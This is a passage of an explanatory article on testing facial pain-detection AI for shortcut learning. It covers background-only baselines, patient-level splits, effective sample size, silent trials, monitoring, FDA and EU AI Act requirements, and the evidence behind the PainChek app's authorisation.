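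The unit has reason to stop if the clips lack a combination such as pain without a tube. No later analysis of those clips could fully separate tubes from pain, so the unit would have to record more patients. If every combination is present but the numbers are uneven, rebalancing the clips can sometimes fix the problem.

Sedation needs to be handled separately because it may reduce pain and also hides signs of it. Deeply sedated patients will often have a face score of 0, however much pain they feel. Rebalancing the clips can't correct those labels. The hospital would need other evidence, such as the patient's response when staff lighten the sedation, or would have to exclude deeply sedated patients.

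The table covers only what somebody recorded. Nobody is likely to have noted that one of the cameras was slightly out of focus.

### A network that never sees the patient

To look for unrecorded cues, the developers train another network on the background alone. They use the covered-face test described earlier, but with a larger rectangle that also hides the shoulders and hands, which can show pain too. Only walls, equipment and staff remain visible, so the AUC on new patients should be close to 0.5.

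If a network trained only on the background of the images has an AUC clearly above 0.5, the developers have to find out why before the system is deployed. Suppose this network reaches 0.75 and the network trained on the full images reaches 0.80. Most of the second network's performance above chance could then come from the room. With few patients, an AUC can also differ from 0.5 by luck. Shuffling the labels and retraining several times gives an idea of how large such differences can be.

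As a simpler check that needs no pain labels, developers could plot video frames using principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which images differ, and colour them by ward or camera to see whether they group that way. Liu and colleagues applied this analysis to brain scans from four sites. Before they standardised the images, the largest differences were between the sites.

Background cues can easily enter a dataset when patients record themselves at home. In *Intelligent Sight and Sound*, Ordun, Cha and colleagues (2022) asked cancer patients to film themselves in a bright room, preferably against a white wall. But one patient sat in front of a door with letters and numbers on it, and others filmed in glaring sunshine or in the dark. Each patient had one pain label for the whole study, so a sign visible in only one patient's videos would always appear with the same label.

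A background network can't detect shortcuts on the face itself, such as tape, swelling or the way light falls on the skin. Even if it predicts pain accurately, the full camera system may not use the background.

### About 48,000 frames, 25 people

Every subsequent test needs a patient-level split, meaning that no patient appears in both the training and test data. If the developers can't show this, the system should not be deployed, because its accuracy could come from recognising individual patients rather than pain.

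The split also affects how much data the developers really have. The 48,398 frames in the UNBC archive sound like plenty, but they show only 25 people, and a network that misreads one frame of a face will tend to misread others. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same person. For an accuracy estimate, ρ describes how similar the network's errors are within a person. UNBC has 48,398 frames, an average of 1,936 per person. If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 1,935 × 0.1 = 194.5, and the effective sample is 48,398 / 194.5, or about 249 frames.

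The correlation has a large influence on the result. The last column shows the approximate 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 80%:

| Correlation within a person | Effective number of frames | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48,398 | ±0.4 points |
| 0.01 | 2,378 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 249 | ±5 points |
| 0.5 | 50 | ±11 points |
| 1 | 25 | ±16 points |

Longer recordings barely increase the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1, it cannot exceed 25/0.1 = 250, even with a million frames per person. Filming ten more people for the same length of time would raise it to about 348.

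The formula assumes that everybody contributes the same number of frames and that any two frames of a person are equally correlated. In video, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, while frames recorded on different days may differ a lot. The value of 0.1 is only an example, so developers should estimate ρ from their own results. The effective sample of 249 still comes from only 25 faces. For a fixed feature such as a beard, ρ is 1, so the effective sample is 25.

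The dataset collected by Ordun and colleagues is an extreme example, with 189,999 frames but only 29 patients, each with a single label. When they tested a network on the faces of patients it had not been trained on, it distinguished pain from no pain with an average accuracy of 56.8%. Answering "pain" for every patient would have given 55.2%, since 16 of the 29 were in the pain group.

The hospital can use the formula to plan the study of the intensive-care camera. Estimating a detection rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes an effective sample of about 246 clips of patients in pain. If each patient provides 20 such clips, the study needs 36 patients when ρ is 0.1 and 83 when it is 0.3. Deployment should stop if the lower end of the confidence interval is below the minimum the hospital set in advance.

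Even a large study with a correct split can't reveal a shortcut that the new patients share with the old ones.

### Heatmaps and staged video

Before looking at any heatmaps, the developers should draw the regions where they expect evidence of pain. For patients with a tube, these will mostly be in the upper face, because the tube and tape cover much of the mouth. They should then calculate the corrected inside ratio, μ_w, separately for correct alerts and false alarms. This ratio is 1 when relevance is spread evenly over the image.

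Two findings are reasons not to use the camera on patients: a ratio near 1 for correct alerts, and false alarms in which the relevance lies mainly on the tape. A high ratio is weaker evidence in the camera's favor, because swelling around the eyes would produce a high ratio as easily as tightened eyelids would.

Intervention tests can show directly whether forbidden cues affect the pain score. The hospital could film 20 comfortable volunteers in an intensive-care bed, with and without a tube taped to the cheek, by day and by night, and with and without a nurse leaning over them. The score should hardly change. The volunteers would then imitate a grimace while everything else stayed the same, and the score should rise. If the taped tube alone raises the score as much as a grimace does, the system isn't ready for use.

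Hospital staff can run these tests themselves if the company lets them submit videos and see the scores. Liu and colleagues note that companies rarely release a model's code and parameters, but say this kind of access provides most of the benefit of having them. The tests cover only the cues somebody thought of, and healthy volunteers don't have the swollen, sedated faces of many intensive-care patients.

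### Other hospitals and small groups of patients

Good average performance can hide serious failures in some groups of patients. The hip-fracture detector had an overall error rate of 2.5%, but the rate was 50% in patients with abnormal bones or joints. The auditors discovered this by looking through the errors for common features, then labelling every hip that had an abnormality. Liu and colleagues also report that a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without.

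The pain camera needs the same comparison for patients with and without a tube, a swollen face, dementia or a brain injury, and for different ages and skin tones. It also needs a test at a hospital with different cameras and rooms, ideally one where tubes and pain are less closely linked. If the detection rate falls below the agreed minimum in any group, the hospital has to exclude that group or stop.

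Excluding patients isn't always a good solution. Staff must be able to recognise the excluded patients before using the camera. Liu and colleagues also warn that some groups could end up with worse care. In a pain system, the excluded patients might well be those with dementia, who were among the main patients it was built to help.

Some small groups will show poor results by chance, so Liu and colleagues treat such results as warnings to confirm in a larger sample. Data from an external hospital can also contain the same shortcut, as with the chest drains.

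### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent trial, the system analyses video of patients in real time, but the staff treating them don't see its output. Nurses score pain at randomly chosen times, and the developers compare those scores with the system's. This tests the whole system under the conditions in which the hospital would use it, including turned heads, missing video and night-time lighting.

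*The silent trial* describes a model that researchers developed to detect blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 before the silent trial but 0.50, no better than guessing, at the start of it. The distributions of patsignts' ages and of the affected side differed from those in the original data, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two silent datasets.

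A silent trial also shows how often the alarm would sound. *Accelerating health system innovation*, which describes the process at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, lists alerts per shift and the time needed to evaluate each alert among the measures for judging a model.

The classifier from Taiwan shows why these measures matter. Its video version, used without a pain-free reference picture of the patient, distinguished grimaces from relaxed faces with 89.1% accuracy and detected 83.4% of grimaces. The published figures are consistent with a test that had equal numbers of grimacing and relaxed clips. That would mean false alarms on about 5.3% of relaxed clips, with 94% of alerts correct.

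On the ward, grimaces were much rarer. Of all the usable videos that Wu and colleagues recorded, 5,717 showed a relaxed face and 382 a grimace. At the same error rates, the classifier would give 319 correct alerts and 304 false ones, so almost half of the alerts would be wrong. If it judged one 20-second clip after another for a 12-hour shift, it would give about 115 false alerts for a patient who stayed relaxed throughout. Requiring several positive clips in a row would reduce that number, but by less than if errors in neighbouring clips were independent.

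The hospital should stop if the detection rate is too low or if the nurses could not respond to all the alerts. It should set both limits before the trial starts.

There is little agreement on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 relevant articles from 2015 to 2025, which varied widely in terminology and description, and found no formal guidelines. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe CANAIRI, an international collaboration, and discuss the value of evaluating AI locally. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, CANAIRI is developing guidance, and McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory when adopting medical AI.

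A successful silent trial doesn't show that the camera helps patients. Nobody has acted on its alerts, so nobody knows whether nurses would respond to them, ignore them or give more opioids. *AI as an intervention* distinguishes measuring a model's behaviour in the background from measuring its effect on patients, which calls for a prospective study, preferably a randomised trial. For pain, such a trial should measure drug doses and time on the ventilator as well as pain scores. Clinicians have followed biased models even when shown explanations, so it isn't safe to assume that staff will correct the camera's mistakes.

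### Monitoring after launch

Once staff can see the alerts, the alerts start to influence the labels. A nurse who comes to the bed because of an alarm may be more likely to score the face as tense, and the camera will then seem more accurate than it is. To avoid this, the hospital needs regular checks by nurses who don't know what the camera reported. These checks need to include patients for whom no alarm sounded, because pain the camera missed would otherwise almost never be recorded.

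Grimaces are rare in random checks. In the Taiwanese recordings, 4.9% of the usable videos had a score of 2, even though the researchers filmed particularly around painful procedures. At that rate, collecting 50 grimaces would take about 1,000 checks. The hospital could schedule extra checks during procedures, but should report them separately because they don't represent a normal day.

Liu and colleagues describe "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum performance levels agreed in advance. If performance falls below one, staff immediately stop using the device. For the pain camera, thresholds could cover the detection rate, false alarms per shift and the difference in performance between patient groups. The hospital should also track opioid and sedative doses, and repeat the earlier tests after any change to the software, cameras, lighting or method of securing tubes.

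Stopping the system suddenly can also cause harm if nurses have come to rely on its alerts and check patients less often. The plan for withdrawing it therefore has to include a return to regular manual assessments.

Hospitals have few examples to follow when monitoring, adapting or retiring a model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found that studies repeatedly called for clear responsibilities and retirement plans but offered limited direct evidence of what organisations do in practice. Monitoring can show that performance has changed, but finding the cause means going back to the earlier tests.

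### Two published systems

Neither the Taiwanese classifier nor a more recent network for facial pain comes close to completing the sequence. Sankoh, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Facial Pain Assessment Using Dual-Attention CNN*, used 5,840 BioVid images, 4,212 of them to train their network. One of its attention modules gives more weight to certain parts of the face, and the other to certain feature maps. The network sorts each image into one of five pain levels. The two papers report the following:

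| Step | Wu and colleagues | Sankoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target and permitted cues | Nurse's face score; image cropped to the brow area | PSPI-based pain levels; relevant Action Units named |
| Cues compared with labels | Not reported | Not reported |
| Background-only baseline | Not reported | Not reported |
| Patient-level split | 60/20/20 split, unit not stated | Reported |
| Area-corrected explanations | No heatmaps | Heatmaps judged by eye |
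| Intervention tests | Not reported | Not reported |
| Other sites and subgroups | One hospital, no subgroup results | No external test or subgroup results |
| Silent trial | Not reported | Not reported |
| Monitoring after launch | Not reported | Not reported |

Wu and colleagues studied the right kind of patient and sensibly cropped the image to the area between the hairline and nose, which removes most of the tube but can't remove lighting or swelling. They also filmed patients particularly before and after procedures such as suctioning the airway. If grimaces were more common afterwards, signs of a recent procedure, such as a different head position, could predict the label. The nurses who scored the patients were at the bedside and presumably knew about the procedure, which could have influenced their judgement.

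The most serious gap is the missing detail about how the researchers split the data into training and test sets. The 746 clips came from 63 patients, and the researchers used 50 frames from each clip. If they divided the clips or frames at random, nearly every test patient would also have been in the training set. The test without a reference picture, which they present as mimicking a new patient, doesn't do so if the network has already trained on that patient's face.

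Patient selection is another problem. Wu and colleagues enrolled 341 people but used only the 63 who had clips with all three scores, because their method learns by comparing pictures of the same person. A hospital can't know on admission who will later produce all three. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models on live medical records, notes that a silent trial can uncover exclusion criteria like this one, which become observable only after the model has to make its prediction. The classifier also excluded faces turned more than 30 degrees to the side, up or down, so a camera using it would have periods with no result.

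Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single hospital, but argue that this should be partly offset because the hospital's pain management follows the guideline. Following the guideline may make the labels more comparable with those of other hospitals, but it doesn't address differences in cameras, rooms or patients.

Sankoh and colleagues report a patient-level split and 90.19% accuracy on the test set. But in cross-validation, where they tested the network on a different part of the data each time, accuracy averaged only 83.60%, with a standard deviation of 1.55 points. The test set may have contained easier faces, since a fifth of BioVid's 87 people is only about 17. A leak, where images of the same person are in both the training and test sets, could also raise test accuracy. The validation set has 468 images, exactly a tenth of the 4,680 images outside the test set, which is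 what a random split by image would produce and a split by person would match only by coincidence. This match doesn't prove there was a leak, but publishing a list of the people in each set would settle the question.

The labels also need explaining. BioVid's own labels are heat levels, but Sankoh and colleagues describe PSPI scores from 0 to 10. The PSPI formula also goes up to 16, not 10. The first step is incomplete until it is clear who scored the faces and how.

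Heatmaps that highlight the mouth, eyes and forehead are not enough to confirm that the network uses clinically relevant areas, although they have been taken as confirmation. These areas cover much of a cropped face, so without a relevance ratio corrected for their size, there is no way to tell whether the relevance is concentrated there. Heatmaps from the last feature maps, which have only 8 by 8 positions, would also be too coarse to separate the brow from the eyelid.

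Sankoh and colleagues call their network "clinically calibrated" because its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of only 3.1%. They measured this on healthy volunteers, using a dataset with about equal numbers of images at each pain level. If severe pain makes up 20% of those images but is as rare on a ward as grimaces were in Taiwan, an output of 50% for severe pain should correspond to a true probability of about 17%, even if the network reads patients' faces as well as it read the volunteers'. It will probably read them less well, because the volunteers had no breathing tubes or facial swelling.

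## What regulators and reporting standards require

None of the main American or European texts on medical AI explicitly requires a developer to test whether a network depends on a shortcut. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest, with a draft guidance that describes the problem well but isn't binding. European law has broader requirements for data and robustness that could cover shortcuts, but they won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Reporting standards for journal articles make some shortcuts easier for readers to spot but don't require researchers to look for them.

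### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists what a company should submit when applying to sell a device that uses AI. The agency published it for comment in January 2025, and in July 2026 its website still labelled it a draft, not for implementation. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, because FDA guidance consists of recommendations.

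FDA staff warn that a network can learn features specific to a scanner, a hospital or a group of patients. Their examples include a dataset in which one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients, and melanoma photographs that contain a ruler. They add that such a correlation is particularly hard to find when the test data also contain it, as in the hypothetical hospital with the bright treatment room.

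The FDA recommends that companies name every clinical site, give the dates of data collection and describe the equipment. If clinicians supplied the labels, the company should state how many there were, what information they had and how much they disagreed. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A model could still perform well at three such sites by using a shortcut. For example, if all three hospitals filmed painful procedures in brighter rooms, the model could rely on the lighting instead of signs of pain.

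Companies should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site, equipment (such as camera brand) and other relevant confounding factors. Results for each camera could show that a network relies on image quality. But the company decides which other factors are relevant, and it needs enough patients for a firm result in a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group.

The precision study that the FDA recommends comes close to an intervention test. A company measures the same patient several times, under the same or different conditions. The FDA notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to rotation, noise and changes in light, especially when the software runs on an ordinary smartphone. Filming a comfortable patient in bright and dim light would reveal the lighting shortcut. However, these studies are meant to measure how much the output varies, and the FDA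 accepts that some devices don't need one. The FDA also doesn't suggest adding a breathing tube or a bed rail to see whether the score changes.

The FDA also addresses software that rejects poor images. Suppose an app rejects the videos of 20 out of 100 patients because they turned their heads, and is right for 72 of the other 80. Its reported accuracy is 90%, but it gave a correct answer for only 72% of the patients. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and calculating the results counting them all as wrong.

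Companies don't have to provide heatmaps. The FDA warns that explanations can significantly mislead users and recommends appropriate testing of any explanations a company includes. It doesn't specify the tests, so a company could show that nurses understand a heatmap without checking whether the heatmap changes when somebody randomises the network's weights.

### Planned changes to a model

Retraining can introduce a shortcut that an earlier version of a network didn't have. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a company can submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time.

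The FDA first finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current final version is dated 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review.

How well a plan protects patients depends on its tests. If a company checks every update on the same recordings, and those recordings contain the shortcut, updates that rely on the shortcut will pass. Testing each update with the staged videos of comfortable volunteers would be a better check, and a company could include this in its plan.

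### European rules for devices and for AI

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 treats pain software like other medical software and has no rules specific to machine learning. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence that the device performs as intended, manage its risks and monitor it after launch. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. Software in that class or higher must be examined by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to assess devices. The notified body could ask for evidence about shortcuts, but the Regulation doesn't specifically require it to.

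The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Under Article 10, developers have to document where their data came from, examine the data for biases that could affect people's health, and take account of the setting where the system will be used. A link between the treatment room and pain could count as such a bias. But the article doesn't prescribe a method for finding biases, and a developer who looked only at age, sex and ethnicity would miss this one.

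Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings. Different lighting in a second hospital seems to be such an inconsistency. But a developer might test robustness only by adding slight noise to videos from the first hospital, which would not detect the lighting shortcut.

Articles 13 and 14 require developers to tell hospitals how accurate the system is and what its known limitations are, and to design it so that staff can interpret its output, override it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements offer weak protection against a shortcut. In the randomised study of hospital clinicians, biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy even when the explanations highlighted irrelevant features.

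In 2026, the EU postponed these duties for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. For uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants, they now start on 2 December 2027. Devices already on sale when the duties begin generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so an existing pain app could remain exempt for longer. The rules may change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

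### Why the AI Act doesn't treat pain as an emotion

The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. Under Recital 18, emotion recognition covers states such as happiness, anger and disgust, but explicitly excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties itself.

As a result, a system that only assesses pain isn't high-risk just because it analyses faces. The duty to inform people that an emotion-recognition system is analysing them doesn't apply to it, and neither does the ban on most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Other laws, including those on medical data, still apply.

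A pain system can still be high-risk as a medical device, in which case the later starting date applies. But if its maker successfully argued that the system needed no notified body, Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15 would probably not apply to it.

The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a network intended to assess pain is still a pain system under the Act even if it has learned cues that make it confuse disgust with pain. If the same software also reported fear or sadness, that function would count as emotion recognition.

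### What reporting standards can expose

Reporting standards are checklists for research papers. Four of them cover different stages of testing medical AI:

| Standard | Type of study | Information that could expose a shortcut | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | Data sources, data split, results by hospital and subgroup | A cue that all the hospitals share |
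| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Dataset details, reference standard, possible bias | A cue that nobody recorded |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with patients | Errors, and disagreements between staff and system | A cue that rarely causes an obvious error |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial | Selection and quality of input data, analysis of errors | A cue that works at every trial site |

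For the studies described earlier, reporting results by hospital would show the pneumonia network's weaker performance within each hospital, and fully describing the data sources would show that the COVID-19 images came from a separate collection. TRIPOD+AI also covers how researchers divided their data, which the Taiwanese study of intensive-care patients did not report.

None of the four checklists requires a background-only network or an intervention test, so researchers can complete every item and still publish a network that depends on a shortcut. In the hypothetical hospital, they could report the site, the patient-level split, the 95% accuracy and the results by age and sex. A reader would still have no reason to suspect the lighting unless they also described which patients they had filmed in which room.

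CONSORT-AI is more useful for judging whether a system helps patients. A trial could show that nurses with a pain camera treat pain better than nurses without one, even if the network sometimes responds to the wrong cue. The trial would not show whether the benefit would continue in a hospital with different rooms.

The FDA cites DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI in its draft as resources for planning studies, so companies can use them but don't have to.

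### PainChek, an authorised facial pain app

PainChek is a smartphone app for assessing pain in people who can't reliably describe it, mainly people with dementia. According to Dementia Australia, researchers at Curtin University received a grant in 2013 to develop the prototype. Brett and Severn, in a Canadian review of the technology, explain that the AI automates only part of the assessment. For the nine of the 42 items that concern the face, it uses Action Units to identify movements associated with pain. The carer then answers yes-or-no questions about other signs, such as the person's voice and movements, and the app adds up the results.

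The app was already on sale in several countries before it reached the United States. Stockhead's *PainChek's AI app set to transform pain detection beyond words* lists clearances in Australia, Canada, the EU, New Zealand, Singapore, Malaysia and the UK. Stockhead also reports that a later version, which also records patients' own pain ratings, has clearance in Europe, the UK and Australia. Researchers could use those ratings to check the face score in people who can still describe their pain.

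The FDA authorised the adult app in October 2025 through its De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the American market. Its order (FDA, 2025) limits the app to non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Trained staff may use it only alongside other clinical information. In Australia, TGA's *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd* (2025) permits a broader description, in advertisements that mention other healthcare settings and other communication disorders. This approval covers advertising wording, so it isn't evidence that the app works equally well in all those groups.

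### The evidence behind the American authorisation

The main evidence came from a study in American nursing homes. Cotton reports in *PainChek prepares FDA De Novo submission for smartphone app* that the study recruited 105 residents at five sites in Iowa and New York. It compared the app with the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer scores signs such as facial expression, vocal sounds and body language. Gray, whose company managed the study, adds in *PainChek® secures FDA De Novo Clearance with clinical management from Donawa Lifescience* that it lasted 16 weeks and that each resident had up to 10 paired assessments.

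That makes at most 1,050 pairs. If pairs from the same resident had a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size would be about 284. This is still far more informative than the 25 people in the UNBC archive, and the participants were the kind of patients who would use the app. There were also five sites, more than the three the FDA later gave as an example in its draft, though all five were in only two states.

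According to the registered protocol, *PainChek® US Validation Nursing Home Study*, each rater used either the app or the Abbey scale. This is sensible, because one person filling in both could make the scores agree. But PainChek trained both groups of raters, and staff who know a resident may share the same beliefs about that person's pain.

Agreement between the total scores is also weak evidence about the face software, because staff supply most of the answers. Suppose their answers alone correlate at 0.85 with the Abbey score. If the face software added pure noise, with a standard deviation one third that of the staff's answers, the total would still correlate at 0.85 / √(1 + 1/9) = 0.81. A study could therefore validate the whole app even if its neural network contributed nothing. Researchers could rule this out only by reporting the face score separately and comparing it with Action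 Units scored by trained people.

The FDA's order does not require that comparison. It requires clinical testing of accuracy and test-retest reliability against a relevant reference standard, in the intended patients and under the expected conditions of use. Testing reliability does not detect a shortcut that stays the same between tests. If a network mistakes a permanent crease between the brows for a lowered brow, it will repeat the error in every test and appear highly reliable.

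The company also has to describe the people whose data it used for training and any groups for whom the app may not perform as expected, but it doesn't have to report results for particular confounders. The FDA has set stricter terms for an imaging device, whose labelling must summarise performance for all demographic subgroups and relevant confounders, according to the requirements reproduced by Innolitics. The PainChek order creates a category of device, so similar products will have to meet the same requirements as PainChek.

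In its *European Patent announcement*, PainChek claims that the American results were consistent across demographic groups and device platforms. Consistent results on different phones would be some evidence against a shortcut based on the camera, but would not rule out one based on the residents' faces or rooms.

There is less independent evidence. The American study isn't independent, because the company had a role in training the raters. Brett and Severn's review is independent, but it only summarises existing evidence. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (2025), a conference abstract, again uses the Abbey scale for comparison and describes the AI's facial ratings as objective. Software applies the same rule to every face, but that rule could still include a shortcut.

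Staged videos like those suggested for the intensive-care camera would directly test whether the app relies on shortcuts, if researchers recorded the face score separately from the carers' answers.
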